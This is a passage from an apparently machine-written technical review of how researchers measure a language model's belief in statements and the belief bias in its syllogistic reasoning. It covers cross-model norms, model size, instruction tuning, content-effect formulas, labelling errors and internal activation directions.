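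The 150 statements from ordinary text in the study by Abassy and colleagues are the closest to the conclusions of syllogisms, and the 12 models agreed only moderately on them. On half of these statements, the models' ratings had a standard deviation of more than 22.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With that much spread, two models typically differ by about 32 points, enough to move a conclusion from one side of the scale to the other. This is strong evidence against using one model's norms for another, except in textbook cases such as "Dogs are mammals".

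A researcher who still wants to use one model's norms for another can first test both models on a sample of boundary items and common misconceptions. If the labels match on 45 of 50 items, agreement is 0.90 with a standard error of 0.04.

### When size changes the measurement

A small model and a larger one from the same family can also get different scores because the small one handles the question badly. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took this idea from research on children, who may fail a test because they don't understand what the experimenter wants. Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

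For predicting words and judging grammar, the researchers compared the probabilities of the text itself with answers to a question about it. For analogies and trick questions, they compared choosing between given answers with writing one. The easier format, which is the first in each pair, usually gave better results, but its advantage generally shrank as models grew. This decrease was statistically reliable for every task except the trick questions. In copies of one model saved during training, abilities appeared earlier when tested with the easier format.

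Suppose a model with 2 billion parameters rates a false conclusion 5 out of 7, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family rates it 2. Hu and Frank's results suggest repeating the measurement in an easier format before concluding that the models differ in how believable they find the statement. If both give "False" a much higher probability than "True", the smaller model probably had trouble with the rating scale.

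The trick questions show that model size can also change which answer is preferred. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The correct price for the coat is $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The larger models strongly preferred tempting answers to correct ones, while the small models slightly preferred the correct ones. The hardest sentences in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* also showed that log-probabilities from larger models are not always a better guide to plausibility.

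Small models can be less consistent as well. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* had models rate how probable one statement is given another, five times per item. The reliability of the ratings was 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.95 for the 70-billion-parameter version, but about 0.97 for both the small and the large Qwen2.5. The highest expected correlation between two sets of ratings is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. That limit is 0.85 for the two Llamas and 0.97 for the two Qwens, so the Llamas could seem to differ even if their underlying judgments were identical.

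Whether norms carry over also depends on the material. In the metaphor study by Mangiaterra and colleagues, two smaller models performed about as well as GPT-4o only in English. Models in the same family can also share a response bias that looks like a belief. In *SWORD* (2026), a study of true and altered factual statements, Qwen3 models tended to answer "False". Norms taken from those models would include that bias, so the correction for an empty statement has to come from the model under test.

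### One belief behind sixteen answers

A norm is useful only if it predicts what the model does elsewhere, and this also varies with capability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's answers to many different questions. They used nine models, including Gemma 3 4B and GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases of each of three problems:

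- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a medical profile;
- whether a certain player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf, given the transcript so far;
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

Each model gave 16 answers per case. Three reported a probability, once as a number, once on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented each of four risk levels in three ways that should lead to the same choice. For example, a model might have to screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%, consider a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise, or treat a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test.

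Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. The stated number equals *z* on average. For each decision,

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, the model says "yes" 10% of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when it is 0.25 and 90% of the time when it is 0.5.

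After fitting α and β for each decision, the researchers took new cases, inferred *z* from some of the answers and predicted the rest. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models reached 0.80 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden quantity did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate even for a type of problem left out of the fitting.

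The stated number alone keeps over 90% of this predictive power in the best models and considerably less in weak ones. This share counts only concordance above 0.50, the level expected from guessing. If all the other answers give a concordance of 0.90 and the stated number gives 0.87, it keeps 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. Weak models also treated equivalent decisions differently, often needing a stronger belief to accept a bet than to follow the matching threshold. Asking two models from the same family for a probability in the same way can therefore produce a good norm for the larger model and a poor one for the smaller.

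These cases are detailed medical, game and forecasting problems, not bare statements such as "Some cigarettes are not addictive." Smolin and Wilder also fitted each model separately, so they didn't test whether one model's beliefs predict another's decisions. Their method could test this by inferring *z* from one model's answers and using it to predict those of another model in the same family.

Even a single model's beliefs vary somewhat between runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five lines of reasoning about each case and state a probability five times after each one. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to a case.

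### What further training does to token probabilities

Using a base model's norms for its instruction-tuned version is risky because further training changes the probabilities being measured. Training on example conversations makes the wording of good replies more probable, regardless of what the model believes. Wagner and Abend argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, can then make the model's probabilities more extreme.

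Clear cases usually keep their labels when the model changes, but statements near the boundary may not. For example, suppose further training triples the log-odds of "True" and then lowers them by 1. A statement to which the base model gave a 0.95 probability of "True" rises above 0.999 and keeps its label, while one at 0.55 falls to 0.40 and changes from believable to unbelievable.

In Kauf and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning seldom made log-probabilities a better measure of plausibility and sometimes made them a worse one. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, found that the base version of Llama 2 70B was slightly better than the chat version at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models shared more mistakes, and that this trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models.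 A tuned model might therefore be more like another company's tuned model than its own base version, though none of these studies tested that.

### When a provider withholds the probabilities

Researchers often can't see the probabilities of the model they want to test. In November 2023, they weren't available for GPT-4 or Claude 1.3, and Hu and Frank left out closed models for this reason. Access can change between versions of a model, so researchers should check it for the exact version they use.

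If a company reveals the probabilities of only the few most probable tokens at each step, researchers can usually still compare "True" with "False". If it reveals none, they can sample one-word answers or, with a strong model, ask for a probability. But these methods can't recover the log-probability of a sentence that the researcher supplies, so that score may be unavailable for a closed model.

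Shrivastava and colleagues used the probabilities Llama 2 70B gave its own answers to decide which of GPT-4's answers to trust on 12 sets of questions. They ranked GPT-4's answers by confidence, then averaged its accuracy over every possible share of questions it might answer, starting with the most confident. This average would be 73.5% with random confidence scores. It was 80.5% with GPT-4's own stated confidence, 82.1% with Llama's probabilities and 83.4% with the two combined. GPT-4 had stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of the questions, and Llama's probabilities helped to rank these answers.

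Using one model's confidence as an estimate for a closed model's answers works because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. The estimate doesn't show which answer the closed model favours. If Llama assigned a 95% probability to a statement being true and GPT-4 called it false, the method would record GPT-4's "false" with 95% confidence. The borrowed number would be most misleading where the two models disagree.

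Using one model's probabilities to judge another model also worked badly on longer tasks. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) used Qwen3.8 27B to estimate whether other models working as agents would succeed. Every version of the estimate it tested was poor at telling successes from failures. Multiplying the token probabilities within an action gave values near zero on the harder tasks, because the actions were long.

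## How reasoning experiments label believability, and what wrong labels cost

Experiments on belief bias in language models seldom measure how believable the tested model finds each conclusion. In the best-known ones, the researchers labeled conclusions as believable or unbelievable based on the facts or their own intuition. How much this distorts the results depends on how often a model disagrees with the labels and on which conclusions.

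### The content effect as a number

Bertolazzi and colleagues divide arguments into four groups by validity and believability, and compute a model's accuracy in each. Their formula is

content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid, believable − accuracy on valid, unbelievable) + (accuracy on invalid, unbelievable − accuracy on invalid, believable)]

The result is 0 if believability makes no difference and 1 if the verdicts depend on believability alone.

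The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had conclusions that are true in the real world, and these counted as believable. Ten instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judged whether the syllogisms were valid, first directly and then after reasoning step by step. The table shows the accuracy of two of these models on the 30% of syllogisms kept for testing.

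| Type of argument | Qwen2.5 32B, direct | Qwen2.5 32B, step by step | Qwen3 14B, direct | Qwen3 14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

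When Qwen2.5 answers directly, the two differences are 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, for an average effect of 34.8 points. Step-by-step reasoning cut the effect to 9.6 points, and the ten models as a group showed a similar drop.

Accuracy on an invalid argument is how often a model rejects it. The content effect therefore also equals the average increase in the share of "valid" answers when the conclusion is believable. For the students in the first cigarette experiment of 1983, that increase was 0.65.

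Bertolazzi and colleagues used the models' judgments of the conclusions only to study the models' internal activity, so the content effects in the table use believability labels based on whether the conclusions are factually true.

### Intuition first, ratings afterwards

Lampinen and colleagues wrote their own syllogisms and labelled the conclusions by intuition. They made 12 sets of four arguments. Each set uses the same three categories and covers all four combinations of validity and believability. Some of the believable conclusions are beyond dispute, such as "No flowers are reptiles". Others, such as "Some librarians are healthy people", are probably true but not well known.

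The researchers then checked the labels with people. After finishing the reasoning tasks, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one conclusion they had not yet seen. People agreed far more with conclusions labelled believable than with those labelled unbelievable, and their ratings for versions with invented words fell in between. The first sample had 625 people giving one rating each, so the ratings are a better check on groups of conclusions than on any single one. They don't measure how believable the models found the conclusions.

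All five models in the experiment, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, showed a content effect. Two, Chinchilla and the medium version of PaLM 2, mostly answered according to the content regardless of the logic. The paper reports these effects as charts and statistical tests, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.348 for Qwen2.5.

The models chose between "The argument is valid" and "The argument is invalid", and Lampinen and colleagues corrected for how probable each answer was regardless of the argument. Without the correction, several models called every argument valid. On a simpler task, models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". The answers to this task were themselves believable or unbelievable, so the correction would have removed the bias the researchers wanted to measure, and they left it out.

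### When nonsense counts as unbelievable

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* used 40 arguments in four versions each: the original, one with the premises swapped, and a copy of each with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". The researchers labelled 38 of the 160 conclusions believable and 122 unbelievable. The unbelievable group includes all 80 conclusions with invented words, although nobody has a reason to disbelieve "Some zimons are not glorps".

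Counting nonsense conclusions as unbelievable can make a real effect look smaller. Suppose a model accepts valid arguments 100% of the time when the conclusion is believable, 60% when it is unbelievable and 80% when it is nonsense. If the group labeled unbelievable contains 42 unbelievable conclusions for every 80 nonsense ones, its average acceptance rate is 73%. The measured difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions is then 27 points instead of 40.

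It can also create an effect where there is none. The study's measure of bias is the accuracy on all arguments where the labels for logic and belief agree, minus the accuracy on all those where they conflict. Its published totals imply these numbers of arguments:

| | Believable | Unbelievable | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Invalid | 20 | 22 | 42 |

A model that answers "invalid" to every argument would appear biased, even though its answers don't depend on content. Logic and belief support the same answer for 82 arguments (18 + 22 + 42), and the model gets the 64 invalid ones right, or 78%. They support different answers for the other 78, and it gets the 20 invalid ones right, or 26%. The difference of 52 points is its measured bias.

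More generally, a model whose verdicts don't depend on content has an expected bias of

0.524 × (share of invalid arguments rejected − share of valid arguments accepted)

The table applies this to some of the 14 models, using the accuracy figures in the paper.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments rejected | Reported bias (points) | Expected without any effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
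| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 98% | 46.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 91% | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 100% | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92% | 100% | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 100% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 46% | −13.7 | −24.6 |
| Average of all 14 | | | 10.8 | 6.9 |

A general tendency to answer "invalid" or "valid" could therefore account for most of the reported average. The remaining 3.9 points are not a reliable estimate of belief bias either, because disbelief may be one reason some models reject so many arguments. But Gemma's negative score probably reflects its tendency to accept arguments rather than a preference for unbelievable conclusions.

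The formula from Bertolazzi and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing valid arguments only with other valid arguments, and invalid ones only with other invalid ones, so a model that always answers "invalid" scores 0. Leaving out the nonsense versions would also have solved most of the problem, since the four remaining groups are almost the same size.

The study also compares the models' verdicts with the believability labels. They matched only 56% of the time, and the study concludes that models struggle to judge plausibility. But the prompt asked only whether the conclusion followed, not whether it was plausible. A model that judged validity perfectly would match the labels on 82 of the 160 arguments (51%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched them on 52%.

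### Setting unclear cases aside

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism*, sorted 790 problems more cautiously. They put 98 problems about letters such as A and B in one category, and 50 with unclear or specialised claims, such as "All agnostics are Stoics", in another. They labelled the rest "congruent" if the premises and the conclusion all fitted common beliefs, and "incongruent" if at least one did not.

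This keeps nonsense and many boundary items out of the comparison, but the label now depends on the premises as well as the conclusion. An argument with a true conclusion and an absurd premise counts as incongruent, and a model might fail on it because of the premise.

The congruent and incongruent problems may also differ in difficulty. On 80 multiple-choice problems in English, GPT-3.5 got 72.5% of the congruent ones and 25% of the incongruent ones right. On the same problems in Japanese, it scored 40% and 35%. People who had taken the Japanese version did better on the incongruent problems (59.7%) than on the congruent ones (51.2%), the reverse of belief bias. The percentages suggest that only about 20 of the problems were incongruent, so each answer changed a model's score on them by about five points.

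### What random errors cost

Suppose a model accepts an argument with probability *b* when it believes the conclusion and *u* when it doesn't. A share *m* of the labels is wrong in each group, and the mistakes have nothing to do with how the model judges the arguments. The group labelled believable then contains some conclusions that the model disbelieves, and the other group contains some that it believes:

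acceptance when labelled believable = (1 − *m*)*b* + *mu*

acceptance when labelled unbelievable = (1 − *m*)*u* + *mb*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured effect = (1 − 2*m*)(*b* − *u*)

Each wrong label counts twice, because it removes a conclusion from the right group and adds it to the wrong one. If a fraction *p* of the labels in each group is wrong, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2*p*. This factor is the same for valid and invalid arguments, so it also applies to the content effect as a whole. If the true effect is 0.30, the measured effect is 0.24 with 10% of the labels wrong and 0.15 with 25% wrong. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the measured effect is zero. If the error rates are *p* in one group and *q* in the other, the factor is 1 − *p* − *q*.

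Random labeling errors have little effect on comparisons within one model. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Qwen2.5's content effect by 72%, from 0.348 to 0.096. If 5% of the labels were wrong for that model, the true effects would be 0.387 and 0.107, but the reduction would still be 72%. This assumes that the model finds the same statements believable whether or not it reasons first.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. Suppose a small and a large model both have a true effect of 0.30, but the labels differ from the small model's judgments on 20% of statements and from the large model's on 2%. The measured effects would be 0.18 and 0.29. The large model would look more biased only because it has learned more of the facts that the researchers used as labels.

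None of these four experiments compared log-probabilities, ratings and repeated answers as measures of how believable the tested models found the conclusions, so they can't show how much *m* depends on the choice of measure.

### Errors that are not random

Wrong labels are likely to be most common among conclusions whose believability is doubtful, where they distort the measured effect of belief less. Suppose 90% of the conclusions in each group are clear, and the model accepts arguments for them 65% of the time if it believes them and 35% if it doesn't. For the doubtful 10%, the rates are 52% and 48%. With correct labels, the difference in acceptance rates between the groups is 0.274. Mislabelling every doubtful conclusion lowers it only to 0.266, whereas mislabelling a random 10% of all conclusions would lower it to 0.219.

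Labelling errors that depend on the model's verdicts can make believability appear to affect those verdicts when it doesn't. Suppose a model judges arguments with 100 believable and 100 unbelievable conclusions and accepts half of the arguments in each group, so the true effect is zero. A researcher asks the model to rate each conclusion's believability right after it judges the argument. Accepting an argument raises the model's rating of its conclusion, and as a result 10 unbelievable conclusions are labelled believable. Rejecting an argument lowers the rating, and 10 believable conclusions are labelled unbelievable.

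The group labelled believable now contains 60 accepted arguments, and the other group contains 40. The measured effect is 0.20, although only 10% of the labels are wrong.

Labeling errors can also depend on wording. If a model often misreads negative statements when asked about them alone, norms based on its answers will label many true negative conclusions unbelievable. Negation may also make the arguments harder, so the researcher could mistake difficulty with negation for an effect of belief.

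### A competition decided by a few mistakes

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, devoted Task 11 of its 2026 edition to content effects. Teams were asked to judge syllogisms by their form alone, in English and 11 other languages. The organisers labelled each training example as plausible or implausible according to world knowledge. One example labelled plausible concludes that every canine is a mammal, though its premises don't prove it.

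In Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, a paper by one of the teams, the formula for ranking systems on validity is

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

with accuracy and content effect both in percentage points. The content effect here averages four differences in accuracy, all counted as positive. Two compare plausible with implausible arguments of the same validity, and two compare valid with invalid arguments of the same plausibility. Half of the measure is therefore not about belief. A system that always answers "valid" gets a content effect of 50 points, whereas the formula from Bertolazzi and colleagues would give it 0.

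Because every difference counts as positive, chance differences can't cancel out. Kartáč and colleagues show that a system with the same true accuracy *a* in all four groups, and therefore no bias, still has an expected content effect of about

200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/(π*N*))

where *N* is the number of arguments per group. The English test set had 191 arguments, or roughly 48 per group. At 98% accuracy, the expected effect is 2.3 points, which brings the score down to about 45 out of 100.

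A single mistake is enough to cause most of this drop. It lowers one group's accuracy by about 2.1 points, which changes two of the four differences. The content effect becomes about 1.0, and the score falls from 100 to 58. Kartáč and colleagues found that even with 1,000 arguments, one mistake would lower the score by more than 15 points.

They also simulated many unbiased systems and found that only four of the English entries had a content effect significantly different from what an unbiased system would show. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little the ranking may reveal. On its own, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged 98.4% of the English arguments correctly and had a content effect of 2.13, close to the 2.0 expected from an unbiased system of that accuracy. Its score was 45.7. When the same model only rewrote the arguments in a standard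 form and fixed rules checked their validity, the score was 100, a difference of 54 points that came from about three arguments.

Some of the validity labels in the competition's data were also wrong. On 500 training examples, the system built by Kartáč and colleagues disagreed with the labels 21 times, and in ten of those cases the label was wrong. One argument has the premises that all animals are flightless and that all birds are animals, and the conclusion that no birds can fly. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the label was "invalid".

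Wrong validity labels affect results differently from wrong believability labels. If they occur at random and the groups are equal in size, they lower the measured accuracy of a good system but leave the content effect in Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula unchanged on average. This is because they move arguments from one half of the formula to the other, and the formula averages the two halves.

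### Belief and validity inside the model

Researchers can also look for belief in a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded these numbers just before the model answered. They averaged them over the conclusions the model called true, then subtracted the average over those it called false. The result is a direction from "false" to "true" in the space of possible activity. They computed a direction from "invalid" to "valid" in the same way.

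The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 14B, the similarity between the two directions was 0.53 to 0.64 according to one part of the paper and 0.48 to 0.64 according to another. Directions from two other tasks, distinguishing broader categories from narrower ones and harmful requests from harmless ones, had similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction.

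The researchers then changed the models' activity to see whether the directions affected their answers. In the later layers, adding or subtracting the validity direction reversed nearly all the verdicts on arguments. In some of those layers, the truth direction also reversed many verdicts, and the validity direction could change whether a model called a statement true. This is better evidence than similarity alone that models confuse the two judgments, because changing activity along one direction also changed the other kind of answer.

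Similarity also helped predict the size of the content effect. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.06 larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity. But step-by-step reasoning sharply reduced the effect while leaving similarity about the same, so something other than similarity must explain that reduction.

In a final experiment, Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to remove the bias. They computed the difference between a model's average activity when judging arguments and when judging single statements, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at one layer. In Qwen2.5 this lowered the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model must therefore have made more mistakes on arguments where logic and belief agree. The content effect can be low because errors are spread evenly over the four groups, even if the total number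 of errors has barely fallen.

### Why these directions don't confirm the answers

The researchers built this truth direction from the model's own answers, so it can't be used to check whether those answers reflect what the model believes. Suppose the model misreads "No dogs are cats" and calls it false. The statement then goes into the "false" average, and the direction will tend to place it, and others like it, on the false side. Agreement between the direction and the answer shows that the method can recover answers from the model's activity, but not whether the model read the statement correctly.

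The timing adds to the problem because, just before a model writes "true" or "false", much of its activity in the later layers may only reflect which word comes next. "True" and "valid" are also both words of approval, which could explain some of the similarity between the two directions. The other tasks only partly control for this, since calling one category broader than another expresses no approval.

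The labels still suited the study's purpose of finding out how a model's judgments of truth and validity affect each other.

### Directions that people's judgments can test

An independent test needs labels from another source. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the sentences about baking a cake inside an oven, an airfryer, a freezer and a sigh, and others like them. Researchers labelled the sentences "probable", "improbable", "impossible" or "inconceivable" without using any model's answers. For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues took matching sentences, subtracted the model's activity at the full stop of one from that of the other, and averaged the differences.

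They then tested the directions on pairs of sentences from other studies. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions identified the more plausible sentence at least as often as summed log-probabilities did. This was also true of misleading pairs, in which the impossible sentence uses a word closer to the topic. In one such pair, the impossible sentence has a microscope funding scientific research, and the plausible one has a traveller funding it. In smaller models the directions worked less well, and log-probabilities were better at telling probable events from inconceivable ones.

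The directions also captured differences of degree. Lepori and colleagues used three of them to predict how many people would call an event possible. For each event, they fitted the prediction to people's answers about the other events. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
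| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The comparison somewhat favours the directions, because they give three numbers per sentence and log-probability gives only one. But three random directions did worse than the directions built from the labels, and so did three that capture the main variation in the model's activity.

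A model's internal activity can therefore contain information about plausibility that a sentence's probability obscures. Using this information could help with believability norms when conclusions get nearly the same log-probability or when a model handles rating scales badly. This requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies seldom give for closed models. A direction in that activity learned from sentences about events, such as those involving cakes and freezers, may also fail to sort claims like "Some cigarettes are not addictive" correctly.

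Fitting a direction to people's labels also brings back the original problem with human norms, because the direction may be best at predicting what people would say about a statement, even when the model disagrees with them. Where the direction and the model's answers conflict, the better norm is the one that better predicts which invalid arguments the model accepts.
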